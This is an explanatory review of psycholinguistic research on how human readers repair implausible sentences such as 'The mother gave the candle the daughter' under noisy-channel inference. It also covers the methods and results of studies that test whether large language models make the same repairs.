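# Whether large language models repair implausible sentences the way human readers do

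## How human readers repair implausible sentences

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" is grammatical but implausible. When two nouns follow "gave" with no preposition between them, the first names the recipient and the second names the gift, so the sentence means that the candle received the daughter. Many people nevertheless take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. The first interpretation is the literal reading, which follows from the words and grammar as printed. The second is a repair, or nonliteral reading, in which the reader takes the sentence to mean something plausible that its words and grammar do not express.

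Psycholinguists have used sentences like this for over two decades to find out how much comprehension depends on grammar and how much on expectations about the world. Researchers now give large language models the same sentences and questions. We need the human results to judge whether the models repair the same sentences as people do, as often and for the same reasons. How often people make these repairs is fairly well established, but psychologists still disagree about why they make them.

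### A rule for guessing what someone meant

The most influential explanation goes back to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication of 1948. A speaker intends one sentence, something corrupts it on the way (a slip of the tongue, a typing error, café noise, a lapse of attention), and the listener or reader receives a different one. A sensible reader allows for that. Noisy-channel inference means working out the intended sentence by weighing how likely each candidate is against how likely an error is to have turned it into what arrived. Roger Levy applied the idea to sentence comprehension in 2008, and Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, gave it the form that most later experiments test. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

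P(intended | received) ∝ P(received | intended) × P(intended)

The left side is the probability that the writer meant a particular sentence, given the sentence on the page. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader calculates the right side for every candidate sentence, then scales the results so they add up to one.

P(intended) is the prior, the probability of a sentence before the reader takes the received words into account. Mothers often give candles to daughters and almost never give daughters to candles, so the first meaning has a much higher prior. The prior also depends on how frequent the grammatical structure is, as Bader and Meng (2025) explain in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*. Poliak reports robust effects of this structural prior in Russian in *It’s not What You Say but How You Say It*. Russian readers accept an implausible meaning more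 readily when it comes in a common word order than in a rare one.

P(received | intended) is the probability that the intended sentence would turn into the received one. It depends on the reader's noise model, meaning the reader's assumptions about which errors occur and how often. Gibson and colleagues approximated this probability by counting the word insertions and deletions needed to get from one sentence to the other, a version of Levenshtein distance. The more edits needed, the lower the probability. They also expected any particular insertion, such as a stray "to" in just the right spot, to be much less likely than any particular deletion, because a deletion can only remove one of the few words already in the sentence, while an insertion can add any word in the vocabulary.

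The candle sentence is a double-object (DO) sentence, because both nouns follow the verb with no preposition. To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that writers are 500 times more likely to mean that the daughter got the candle than that the candle got the daughter, and that they drop "to" from one in every 100 sentences that should contain it. The repair then scores 500 × 1/100 = 5. The literal reading has a prior of 1 on this scale and scores about 1, because a sentence nearly always arrives as its writer intended. The odds are 5 to 1 for repair, a probability of 83%.

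The prepositional-object (PO) sentence "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" has the plausible neighbour "The mother gave the daughter the candle". A writer who meant the neighbour would have to add a "to" by mistake to produce the PO sentence. If writers do that once in 1,000 sentences, the repair scores 500 × 1/1,000 = 1/2, so the odds are 1 to 2 and the probability of repair falls to 33%. The two sentences are equally implausible, so the probability differs only because each repair assumes a different error.

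The same invented figures give three more predictions. If a repair assumes that the writer dropped two words, each with a chance of 1 in 100, the odds for it are 500 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 20, and a reader should make it about 5% of the time. If the writer is careless and drops "to" once in 50 sentences, the odds for the candle sentence rise to 10 to 1 (91%). If the writer seems fond of absurdities, so that the plausible meaning is only 100 times likelier than the literal one, the odds drop to even. Gibson and colleagues tested all three predictions.

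### The 2013 experiments

They built their sentences from five pairs of constructions, each with plausible and implausible versions. The table shows the implausible sentences beside the plausible ones that take the fewest insertions and deletions to reach.

| Sentence the participant read | Nearest plausible sentence | Error needed |
|---|---|---|
| The ball kicked the girl. | The ball was kicked by the girl. | two deletions |
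| The girl was kicked by the ball. | The girl kicked the ball. | two insertions |
| Onto the cat jumped a table. | The cat jumped onto a table. | one insertion, one deletion |
| The table jumped onto a cat. | Onto the table jumped a cat. | one deletion, one insertion |
| The businessman benefited the tax law. | The businessman benefited from the tax law. | one deletion |
| The tax law benefited from the businessman. | The tax law benefited the businessman. | one insertion |
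| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | The mother gave the candle to the daughter. | one deletion |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle. | The mother gave the daughter the candle. | one insertion |
| The cook baked a cake Lucy. | The cook baked a cake for Lucy. | one deletion |
| The cook baked Lucy for a cake. | The cook baked Lucy a cake. | one insertion |

After each sentence, participants answered a yes/no question, and their answer indicated whether they had repaired the sentence or read it literally. For the candle sentence, the question was "Did the daughter receive something/someone?", and "yes" indicated repair. For "The ball kicked the girl", it was "Did the ball kick something/someone?", and "yes" indicated a literal reading. Because "yes" meant repair for some sentences and a literal reading for others, a habit of answering "yes" would not be counted as repair on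 every sentence.

Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, a set of lecture slides on this work, gives the averages. Participants read the two-edit sentences literally 93.4% of the time and the one-edit sentences 56.1% of the time. Within the one-edit group, the literal rate was 46.0% where a deletion would explain the sentence and 66.1% where an insertion would. Turned around, people repaired a little over half of the sentences with an apparently missing word and about a third of those with an apparently extra one. (MIT's news story on the paper, *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life*, puts the literal rate for two-edit sentences at about 97%, somewhat above the slides.)

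Repair rates varied by construction. For the datives (the "gave" sentences), Bader and Meng report literal rates of about 50% for implausible DO sentences and about 60% for implausible PO sentences, so readers repaired roughly half of the first kind and four in ten of the second. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023) summarise the other results in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*. Readers repaired fewer than 10% of implausible actives and passives. Literal rates for the businessman sentences were similar to those for the datives, between 50% and 70%, and readers repaired "benefited the tax law", which lacks a word, more often than "benefited from the businessman", which has an extra word. Participants gave the literal answer for plausible sentences over 90% of the time, so inattention can account for only a small part of the repairs.

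Two further experiments changed the sentences that appeared alongside the test sentences. In the first version, each participant had seen the test sentences among 60 fillers, unrelated sentences that hide the purpose of a study. Gibson and colleagues now put errors into 30 of the 60. They added a function word (a grammatical word such as "to" or "of") to ten, removed one from another ten, and swapped neighbouring words in the remaining ten. Literal readings of the one-edit test sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. Because the test sentences themselves had not changed, this result most directly supports the idea that readers estimate an error rate.

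The other experiment raised the share of implausible sentences from 1 in 8 to 5 in 16, and literal readings of the one-edit sentences rose from 56.1% to 72.6%. Readers who keep meeting absurd sentences stop treating each one as a mistake. But according to Gibson's slides, participants read 80 sentences in the first version and 160 in this one, so they also had twice the practice, which could also explain the rise. Later German experiments by Bader and Meng make that explanation less of a concern, since they too found a sharper pattern of repair when implausible sentences were scarce.

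Poppels and Levy replicated the main findings in 2016. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, found again that readers, in this case 40 healthy adults, weigh plausibility against the likelihood of the error and make more repairs after reading sentences with mistakes. In that study, the sentence and its question appeared on the same screen, and participants could reread as much as they liked.

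An average repair rate of 50% can come from a mix of readers who mostly repair and readers who mostly answer literally. Ryskin and colleagues point out that participants in these experiments do vary in this way. This variation matters for the theory and for any comparison with a language model. A reader who always chose the most probable interpretation would repair every candle sentence at odds of 5 to 1 and no PO sentence at odds of 1 to 2. Intermediate rates must come from readers choosing in proportion to the odds, readers having different priors and noise models, or guessing. Guessing inflates the number of repairs because a random answer to a yes/no question counts as a repair half the time. Ryskin and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that treats each answer as either the result of real reading or a random guess, and they estimated the two together.

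### Why reversed roles resist repair

More than nine in ten readers take "The ball kicked the girl" literally, even though they know that balls don't kick and could make the sentence plausible just by swapping the two nouns.

The first explanation for the differences in repair rate was the number of edits each sentence needs. Every implausible sentence in the 2013 set, including the candle sentence, can arise from a plausible one by swapping two noun phrases. If readers treated such swaps as a normal kind of error, they should repair all the constructions at the same rate, but they do not. Gibson and colleagues concluded that readers consider only insertions and deletions. The ball sentence needs two of these, which is too many for readers to repair it.

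Poppels and Levy found a sentence that this account cannot explain. If readers can only insert and delete words, repairing "The package fell from the floor to the table" takes four edits, because both prepositions must be deleted and then reinserted in each other's places. Readers should therefore almost never repair it. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary of the study, they often did, though Bader and Meng add that they repaired it less often than the candle sentence and its prepositional-object (PO) version. The noise model should therefore include exchanges, in which two words swap places, but this leaves unexplained why exchanges help readers repair the package sentence and not the ball sentence.

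Zhan and colleagues suspect that readers are less likely to repair a sentence when the repair means exchanging nouns across the main verb. A speaker who had made that error would have to begin "The ball kicked" without noticing, and would probably catch the slip because a ball obviously can't kick. The package sentence has no main verb between its two places, so the speaker has no similar chance to notice. Mandarin offers a test, because its passive puts both nouns before the main verb, with only the marker *bei* between them. A Mandarin reader repairs "Grandma was broken by the bowl" by exchanging the nouns across *bei*, but has to exchange them across the verb to repair "The bowl broke Grandma". Readers repaired the passive more often. Over the whole study, readers most often repaired sentences that needed only one morpheme added or removed, less often those that needed an exchange across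 a preposition, and least often those that needed an exchange across a main verb.

Evidence from German suggests a different conclusion. German marks subject and object on the article (*der* and *den* for masculine nouns), which lets the object come first. *Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen* therefore means "The bone has eaten the dachshund", even though the dachshund comes first. A reader could repair this sentence by swapping either the nouns or the articles. Swapping the articles gives the ordinary *Der Dackel hat den Knochen gegessen*, "The dachshund has eaten the bone". Bader and Meng compared such object-first sentences with equally absurd subject-first ones, such as *Der Knochen hat den Dackel gegessen*.

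They reasoned that exchanging nouns keeps the word order, so if readers consider noun exchanges, both sentence types gain equally from repair and should show the same repair rate. Exchanging articles flips the order. An object-first sentence then becomes plausible and also takes on the subject-first structure, which is about 6.8 times as frequent in the corpus they counted. A subject-first sentence becomes plausible too, but takes on the rarer structure. If readers consider article exchanges, they should therefore repair object-first sentences more often. The results fit this pattern, with many repairs for object-first sentences and few for subject-first sentences or passives. It made no difference whether the exchange crossed a main verb or only an auxiliary, which counts against the explanation from Mandarin.

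Bader and Meng conclude that readers who answer yes/no questions consider exchanging function words of the same category, but not nouns, and only where the exchange yields a more likely structure. The restriction to function words fits English well. Exchanging the two articles in "The ball kicked the girl" changes nothing, whereas exchanging "from" and "to" makes the package sentence sensible. The requirement of a more likely structure seems harder to reconcile with English, because people repaired the package sentence even though the exchange produces the less usual order, "fell to the floor from the table".

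In Bader and Meng's last experiment, participants who were asked to correct implausible sentences frequently exchanged the nouns. People can evidently think of the noun exchange, but they don't use it when answering a question about what they read. Bader and Meng propose that the prior shifts with the task, because being asked to correct a sentence implies that it is wrong, and readers then no longer give its literal meaning any credence. On this view, the human repair rate for "The ball kicked the girl" depends on the task and is much higher for corrections than for questions.

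### What kind of mistake is it?

So far, this discussion has used the terms of noisy-channel inference, in which a reader who concludes that the daughter received the candle is making a reasonable guess about what an unreliable writer meant. Two other accounts treat the same answers as errors but differ on when the error happens.

The case that readers infer the intended sentence rests on how the repair rate varies. Readers repair a sentence more often when the error could come from a dropped word rather than an added one, when one edit would fix it rather than two, and when other sentences in the list contain errors. An experiment that Gibson reports suggests that readers also make corrections while reading, before anyone asks a question. Researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 24 people as they read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing…".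 Some sentences ended in "anecdote", some in "antidote" (a near miss), some in the ungrammatical "anecdotes" and some in "hearse". Nonsense usually produces the N400, a negative wave about 400 milliseconds after the word. The later P600, a positive wave, had long been considered a response to bad grammar, but Gibson and his collaborators proposed that it accompanies correction. As they predicted, it appeared after "antidote" and "anecdotes", where the intended word is easy to recover, but not after "hearse", where it is hard to recover. The experiment tested wrong words rather than reversed roles, so the finding applies to the candle sentence only by analogy.

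Good-enough processing is an older, competing account, in which readers build a shallow, plausible interpretation without fully applying the grammar because that is quick and usually works. Its best evidence comes from sentences that should resist noisy-channel repair. Fernanda Ferreira, and later Kiel Christianson and colleagues, found that people often make mistakes when asked to name the doer or the victim in "The dog was bitten by the man". The nearest plausible sentence is two edits away, but a reader who takes the first noun as the doer, a shortcut Ferreira proposed, reaches the plausible meaning directly.

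Shallow reading is less able to explain the difference between deletions and insertions. A reader who skips the grammar and relies on what mothers, daughters and candles usually do has no obvious reason to repair the DO sentence more often than the PO one. The shortcut of taking the first noun as the doer also doesn't fit the German passives. It would lead readers to understand "The dachshund was eaten by the bone" as saying that the dachshund ate the bone, but Bader and Meng's participants seldom understood it that way. English readers in the 2013 study took passives just as literally. The high error rates on passives seem to come from the task of naming the doer and victim, which is a problem for the view that people misunderstand the sentence as they read it.

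That suspicion leads to the third account, which Bader and Meng had defended in earlier work: readers understand the sentence correctly but make an error afterwards, when they consult their memory of it to answer the question. The large differences in results between tasks support this account. Kane and Slevc (2019), in *Evidence for integration of noisy linguistic evidence and prior expectations*, compared yes/no questions with a task in which people repeated the sentence, and linked the effect of plausibility to moments that highlight the implausible reading, such as checking one's interpretation against a question. Results in German also differ between questions and corrections, although Bader and Meng now explain that difference with a shifting prior, within the noisy-channel framework. Task effects show that a yes/no answer is an imperfect measure of comprehension, but they do not establish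 that comprehension was flawless. Attributing every error to the question also does little to explain a P600 that arises before any question.

Fang (2023), in the master's thesis *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)’s Noisy-Channel Inference*, disputes an assumption behind the 2013 explanation. Gibson and colleagues list noisy surroundings, producers' errors and perceivers' errors as sources of noise, but they explain their data by assuming that participants saw exactly what was on the screen, which attributes all the noise to an imagined writer. Fang objects that reading is itself unreliable and that people regularly overlook swapped or repeated words. Someone who answers that the daughter got the candle may simply have seen a "to" that was not there.

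Levy's original 2008 theory placed the noise in the reader's own perception, and Fang reviews an eye-tracking study by Levy and colleagues that supports it. Participants read "The coach smiled at the player tossed the frisbee by the opposing team". When they reached "tossed", they looked back more often, particularly to "at", than when the sentence had "toward" instead, which resembles no word that would fix it. They seemed to be checking whether "at" had been "as" or "and". But they answered questions about these sentences less accurately, and Fang asks why readers who had gone back to check would still get the meaning wrong.

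Fang's second objection is that nobody was communicating. Participants read isolated sentences with no author, context or purpose, so it is odd to say they were reasoning about what somebody meant. The third objection is to the noise model of insertions and deletions, which the package sentence had already refuted. This weakens the 2013 version of the framework more than the framework itself, since Zhan and colleagues keep the framework and add exchanges of matching items to the list of errors. However, each such addition makes the theory a little easier to fit to whatever readers do.

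The misreading explanation is plausible and testable. In the studies that Fang reviews, readers who noticed that two words had been exchanged slowed down, while the eye movements of those who didn't notice were undisturbed. By that logic, a person who reads the candle sentence without slowing down and gives the repaired answer has probably misread it, while a person who slows down and gives the same answer has more likely made an inference. Until someone sorts the answers this way, the best evidence against pure misreading is indirect. Ryskin and colleagues' readers had the sentence in front of them while they answered, and they still repaired it. The effect of errors in the fillers is also easier to explain if readers estimate an error rate than if they misread, although a reader who has met many mistakes may also begin to read more carelessly. The 54% of missing-word sentences that people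 repair may well include both misreadings and inferences.

### Language models in brief

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in the training text get higher probabilities. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context, −log P(word | preceding words). With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. John Hale proposed surprisal in 2001 as an index of how hard a word is for people to process, and Fang notes that it partly predicts how long readers' eyes rest on a word. The surprisals of all the words add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence, so a researcher can compare "gave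 the candle the daughter" with "gave the candle to the daughter" without putting any questions to the model. This probability resembles the prior in the noisy-channel rule, but it comes without a separate, explicit noise model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, and it continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model is a base model with further training in following requests and answering questions, so researchers can put the experimenters' yes/no questions to it directly. A reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and these may include a restatement of the sentence or a comment that it looks odd.

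## How to tell whether a model read a sentence literally

Researchers often put the psychologists' yes/no questions to a model and infer its interpretation from the answers, but these can easily mislead. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) includes the sentence "The cocktail blended the bartender", a role reversal, which swaps who acts and who is acted on. If a model answers "no" to "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?", it looks like a repair, because the literal reading calls for "yes". But the model may have judged that no such thing happens in the world, whatever the sentence means, or it may favour "no" as an answer to any question. The answer counts as repair only if the model also says "yes" when asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail.

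| "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?" | "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Literal reading |
| No | Yes | Repair |
| No | No | A judgement about what can happen in the world, or a lean towards "no" |
| Yes | Yes | A lean towards "yes", or attention to the words but not their order |

A model could also answer "no" and then "yes" by ignoring the sentence and relying on general knowledge about bars. A third question about something equally likely that the sentence doesn't mention, such as "Did the bartender wash a glass?", would test for this.

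Asking about the plausible event as well as the literal one can change the conclusion. Emura and Sugawara asked seven models about implausible sentences, with and without addition problems to solve at the same time. With the addition problems, all seven denied the literal event more often, but only GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also affirmed the plausible event more often. A researcher who had asked only about the literal event would have credited the other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) with repairs they may never have made.

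Asking only about the plausible event would be no better, because people can wrongly answer "yes" without having repaired the sentence. In *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, Asami and Sugawara (2024) showed 304 English speakers sentences of one to three clauses, removed each sentence from the screen and then asked about an event it described or about the reverse of that event. The majority answer of three people was right on 96.7% of the items where the correct answer was "yes", but on only 76.5% of those where it was "no". Readers did almost as badly on the "no" items after plausible sentences, where a wrong "yes" accepts an absurd event and so can't be a repair. Asami and Sugawara think that these readers had stored the words without working out who did what.

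### Leaning towards yes or no

A bias toward answering "yes" can produce results that resemble the human pattern. An answer of "yes" meant repair for the candle sentence in the first section and a literal reading for "The ball kicked the girl." A model that reads both sentences literally but answers "yes" by default on 30% of trials would seem to repair the candle sentence 30% of the time and the ball sentence never. That looks a lot like the difference between constructions in human readers.

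The best-known evidence of a bias toward answering "yes" concerns models that OpenAI has long since replaced. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT between November 2022 and February 2023. They asked each model ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were grammatical, but the three models together answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and text-davinci-003 did so 89.1% of the time. Overall accuracy was 57%.

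The models' answers were also inconsistent. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. The 80 people who took the same test were more consistent on the ungrammatical sentences and, unlike the models, became more consistent with repetition. The most consistent model was text-davinci-003, very likely because it answered "yes" to almost everything, so consistency on its own is poor evidence of understanding. Because the question was about grammar, these results are evidence of the models' answering habits but provide little information about how they interpreted the sentences.

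In a companion study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) asked seven models and 400 people comprehension questions. The models' answers again wavered, and their accuracy was at chance. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) disputes this finding, using a preregistered study with the same sentences. It argues that the earlier study's design and coding choices overestimated human performance and underestimated the models'.

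A newer paper, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), found the opposite bias in English. It compared two wordings of classification tasks on legal texts, one neutral ("What kind of clause is this?", with two options) and one yes/no ("Is this clause valid?"). All five models tested chose the negative option more often with the yes/no wording. GPT-4o, for example, chose it 1,265 times out of 3,394 with the neutral wording and 2,145 times with the yes/no wording. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

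Braun's counts don't really support his conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. When he asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a model had to answer "yes" to reject the statement. GPT-4o did so 1,918 times, again well above its 1,265 rejections with the neutral wording. The other four models also rejected the statement more often than with the neutral wording. A tendency to reject the statement in the question fits these counts better than a preference for a particular word. Either one would make a model deny that the cocktail blended the bartender.

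Emura and Sugawara, however, report a lean towards "yes" in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini when the models had additions to solve. These models made more errors on implausible sentences when the correct answer was "no" than when it was "yes", while repair alone should produce errors on both. GPT-4o therefore leaned one way on legal clauses and the other way on sentences about bartenders. Because the bias varies with the task, and the newest models tested date from spring 2025, experimenters have to measure it again in each new experiment.

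### Asking for a paraphrase

A researcher can avoid yes/no answers by asking the model to restate the sentence in its own words. "The bartender made a cocktail" is a repair, and "A cocktail put the bartender in a blender" is a literal reading. Some restatements are ambiguous, though, and a model may copy the original wording, which doesn't show how it read the sentence. Bader and Meng's German readers often swapped nouns when correcting sentences but not when answering questions, and a model told to "rephrase this clearly" may likewise treat the sentence as faulty and correct it.

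Some evidence suggests that paraphrases and comprehension questions agree. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested models on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis that later words overturn. The results from paraphrasing the sentences and generating images from them mirrored those from comprehension questions. But garden-path sentences are difficult because of their structure, so the agreement may not hold for sentences whose only problem is an absurd meaning.

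### What a probability can show

A model normally gives "The cocktail blended the bartender" a lower probability than "The bartender blended the cocktail". The lower probability shows that the model detects that the sentence is odd, but not how the model interprets it.

Suppose, using the invented figures from the first section, that two readers both consider the plausible candle sentence 500 times as likely as the implausible one, a difference in surprisal of about 9 bits. One thinks that writers drop "to" once in 100 sentences, so the odds of repair are 5 to 1. The other thinks that they drop it once in 10,000, so the odds are 1 to 20. The first reader usually repairs the sentence and the second hardly ever does, because they have different noise models, which the difference in surprisal doesn't capture.

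Sentence probability is also an imperfect measure of how likely the described event is. *Shades of Zero* (2025) points out that models learn from text full of metaphor and other non-literal language, which affects the probability of sentences that would be absurd if taken literally. Experimenters can tell people to read a sentence literally, but there is no obvious way to make a probability reflect only the literal reading.

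A model may know what is plausible but not use that knowledge to work out what someone meant. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) reports a parallel case with exaggerated prices. Its results suggest that models can have accurate knowledge of the world but lack the reasoning people use to infer the intended number from the stated one.

### Prompts against probabilities

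A researcher who only wants to find out which sentences a model treats as plausible can either ask it or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. They counted how often each method favoured the plausible sentence in pairs that differed only in plausibility.

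When swapping the subject and object made a sentence impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the six models gave the plausible version a higher probability in 93–97% of pairs, compared with 100% for averaged human ratings. For unusual combinations ("The actor won the battle" instead of "the award"), they favoured the plausible sentence in 91–93% of pairs, compared with 99% for people. The hardest pairs swapped two people ("The boy tutored the nanny"), and the models favoured the plausible sentence in 71–82% of them, compared with 95% for people.

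The prompts were far less dependable. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four. Mistral's results for the two-person reversals varied with the wording:

| Method | Chance | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Judge one sentence, given a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
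| Rate one sentence from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Judge one sentence, without a definition | 25% | 14% | 46% |

The score closest to the human 95% came from a prompt, the forced choice given to the instruction-tuned Mistral. Across models and wordings, however, probabilities were much closer to human judgements than prompted answers were. Instruction tuning mostly left the probability scores unchanged or lowered them slightly, with the largest drop in the Mistral figures above. Kauf and colleagues note that larger models might close the gap with people, and the models of 2026 are much more capable than these, but a poor answer to one prompt may still reflect the prompt.

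### Continuations

Kauf and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing interpretation, because it measured how one sentence changes the probability of the next. "The girl had a little beak" is absurd after "Anna was definitely a very cute child" but sensible after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". The key word, here "beak", was more probable after the sensible context in 90–99% of items, depending on the model. The whole second sentence was more probable in only 76–84%. The models adjusted quickly after the surprising word, and the words that followed were sometimes even more probable than in the sensible version. Researchers should therefore measure surprise at the word that causes it. Word probabilities were also a better match than prompting for people's judgements of whether the sentence made sense.

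The same technique could test for repair, even in a base model that can't reliably answer questions. The researcher would measure the probability of "The daughter now had the candle" after "The mother gave the candle the daughter". That continuation is likely in any case, because people own candles, so the researcher would measure how much more likely it is than after a neutral sentence about a mother, a daughter and a candle. If the increase is as large as it is after the plausible "The mother gave the candle to the daughter", the model has treated the two sentences alike. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, describe a finer-grained version by Li and colleagues, who tracked the probabilities of sentences stating rival interpretations after each word of an ambiguous sentence.

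### Four standards of likeness

Two researchers can look at the same data and disagree about whether a model behaves like people, because "like people" can mean at least four things.

The weakest standard requires only that a model's effect go in the same direction as people's. People repair about 50% of implausible DO sentences and 40% of PO ones, so a model that repaired 95% and 90% would pass, as would one that repaired 6% and 2%. This standard is enough to test whether a model is sensitive to the kind of error, since the noisy-channel account predicts the direction of an effect far more firmly than exact repair rates.

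A stricter standard requires a model to match the human rate, and both of those models fail it. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), a later study by Amouyal and colleagues, applies this standard to seven difficult structures. Human and model accuracy differed by an average of 17 percentage points for garden-path structures and 35 for the others, and the models were usually more accurate.

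Matching the distribution of human answers is a different requirement from matching their average, because an average repair rate of 50% can hide a split between readers who mostly repair and readers who mostly don't. With open-ended answers, two groups with equal repair rates may also give quite different paraphrases when they don't repair. Measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence express the difference between two such distributions as a single number.

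Finally, a model can repair the same sentences that people repair. Asami and Sugawara measured this by counting how often a model's answer matched the majority human answer to the same item, including when the majority was wrong. The best of their 24 small versions of BERT, a model from 2018, matched on 74.3% of items. Their figures imply that a model answering "yes" to everything would match on about 60%, and that a model that was always correct would match on 86.6%, because that is how often the majority answer was correct. A perfect literal reader would therefore have scored higher than BERT without sharing any human errors. An item-level score is informative only when compared with baselines like these or when limited to the items that people get wrong.

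### A thousand runs are not a thousand readers

Researchers often put the same question to a model many times and report the percentage of each answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to a given prompt, 1,000 runs will produce roughly 570 to 630 "yes" answers. The runs only estimate that 60%, which the researcher could read directly if the model's provider disclosed token probabilities. According to Shah and Varma, researchers usually interpret such a percentage as the model's confidence. If 60% of a thousand human readers answer "yes", the percentage describes a population, because readers differ in their experience of language, their expectations about errors and how carefully they read. A researcher who treats runs as people in a statistical test will find tiny differences significant, but the finding will hold only for that model with that prompt.

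The percentage also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token, so if "yes" has a 60% probability, the model answers "yes" on practically every run. Emura and Sugawara used temperature 0 for the models that allowed it, and Braun used 1. The same model could therefore appear to repair a sentence every time in one study and 60% of the time in the other. Some researchers try to get more varied answers by prompting a model to answer as different people, but Shah and Varma say the evidence is mixed on whether models can simulate individuals this way. Testing new sentences, new wordings and other models adds more information than further runs.

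New sentences also help with contamination, the accidental inclusion of test material in training data. Psychologists have printed the candle sentence and others like it in articles and lecture slides for more than a decade, usually next to an account of how people understand them. A model may have learned from these that readers take the daughter to be the one receiving the candle, or it may have learned the literal analysis. Contamination could therefore raise or lower the repair rate. New sentences can lose this advantage once they are published. Emura and Sugawara took their 2026 sentences from the collection that Asami and Sugawara had put online in 2024, although the added arithmetic changed how the sentences looked.

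When Asami and Sugawara retrained their best BERT model with 800 additional examples resembling the difficult test sentences, its agreement with human answers rose from 74.3% to 84.3%. Shah and Varma recommend running several different experiments on the same phenomenon, because a single good match may be an accident of the training data.

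## Dropped and added words: the dative sentence test

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested two chatbots on the "gave" sentences from Gibson and colleagues' 2013 study. This is the most direct comparison of models with human readers, because the sentences and the coding of the answers were the same, and Cai and colleagues could compare the models' answers with the individual human ones. They registered the design and analysis of this and the paper's 11 other experiments before collecting any data.

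One chatbot was the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT, from about two weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. In their preprint, first posted in 2023, Cai and colleagues presume that it ran on GPT-3.5. The other was Vicuna, an open 13-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on more than 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Both are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

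The experiment had 20 items, each in four versions. All four versions of an item used the same question, such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?"

| Version | Sentence | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible DO | The mother gave the daughter the candle. | Yes |
| Plausible PO | The mother gave the candle to the daughter. | Yes |
| Implausible DO | The mother gave the candle the daughter. | No |
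| Implausible PO | The mother gave the daughter to the candle. | No |

A Python script simulated a human user and asked for only "Yes" or "No" answers. Cai and colleagues ran 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT, each containing the 20 test items, in one version each, mixed with 40 fillers, much as a human participant would see them. They chose this format partly because ChatGPT sessions were sometimes hard to get at the time. Vicuna received the instructions and one sentence per run, with 1,000 runs for each item and no fillers. Only ChatGPT therefore had earlier sentences and its own earlier answers in its context, so any difference between the two chatbots may come partly from the format.

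### The same direction, at different rates

The table shows how often people and models gave the nonliteral answer. Cai and colleagues give the human means for DO and PO sentences only in a plot, so the two approximate human figures are Bader and Meng's from the first section. The average of these two figures matches the 45% that Cai and colleagues calculated from the individual human answers.

| Sentences | People (2013) | ChatGPT (December 2022) | Vicuna-13B |
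|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible DO | about 50% | 92% | 54% |
| Implausible PO | about 40% | 56% | 47% |
| All implausible | 45% | 74% | 50% |
| All plausible | under 10% | 3% | 37% |

ChatGPT repaired DO sentences more often than PO sentences, as people do, and the difference was statistically reliable. It therefore meets the weakest standard of likeness in the previous section, which is an effect in the same direction. It fails the stricter standard of matching the human rate, because it repaired nearly every DO sentence, whereas people repair about half. The gap between the two constructions was also larger in ChatGPT, at 36 percentage points compared with about 10 in people, and the preprint calls the effect "far greater in ChatGPT than in humans".

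Most of Vicuna's apparent repairs could be ordinary mistakes, even though its rates for implausible sentences alone make it look like the better match. It also gave the wrong answer to 37% of the plausible sentences, which have nothing to repair, and its overall rate for implausible sentences wasn't reliably different. Guessing on every trial would give a rate of 50% in every row, and Vicuna isn't far from that.

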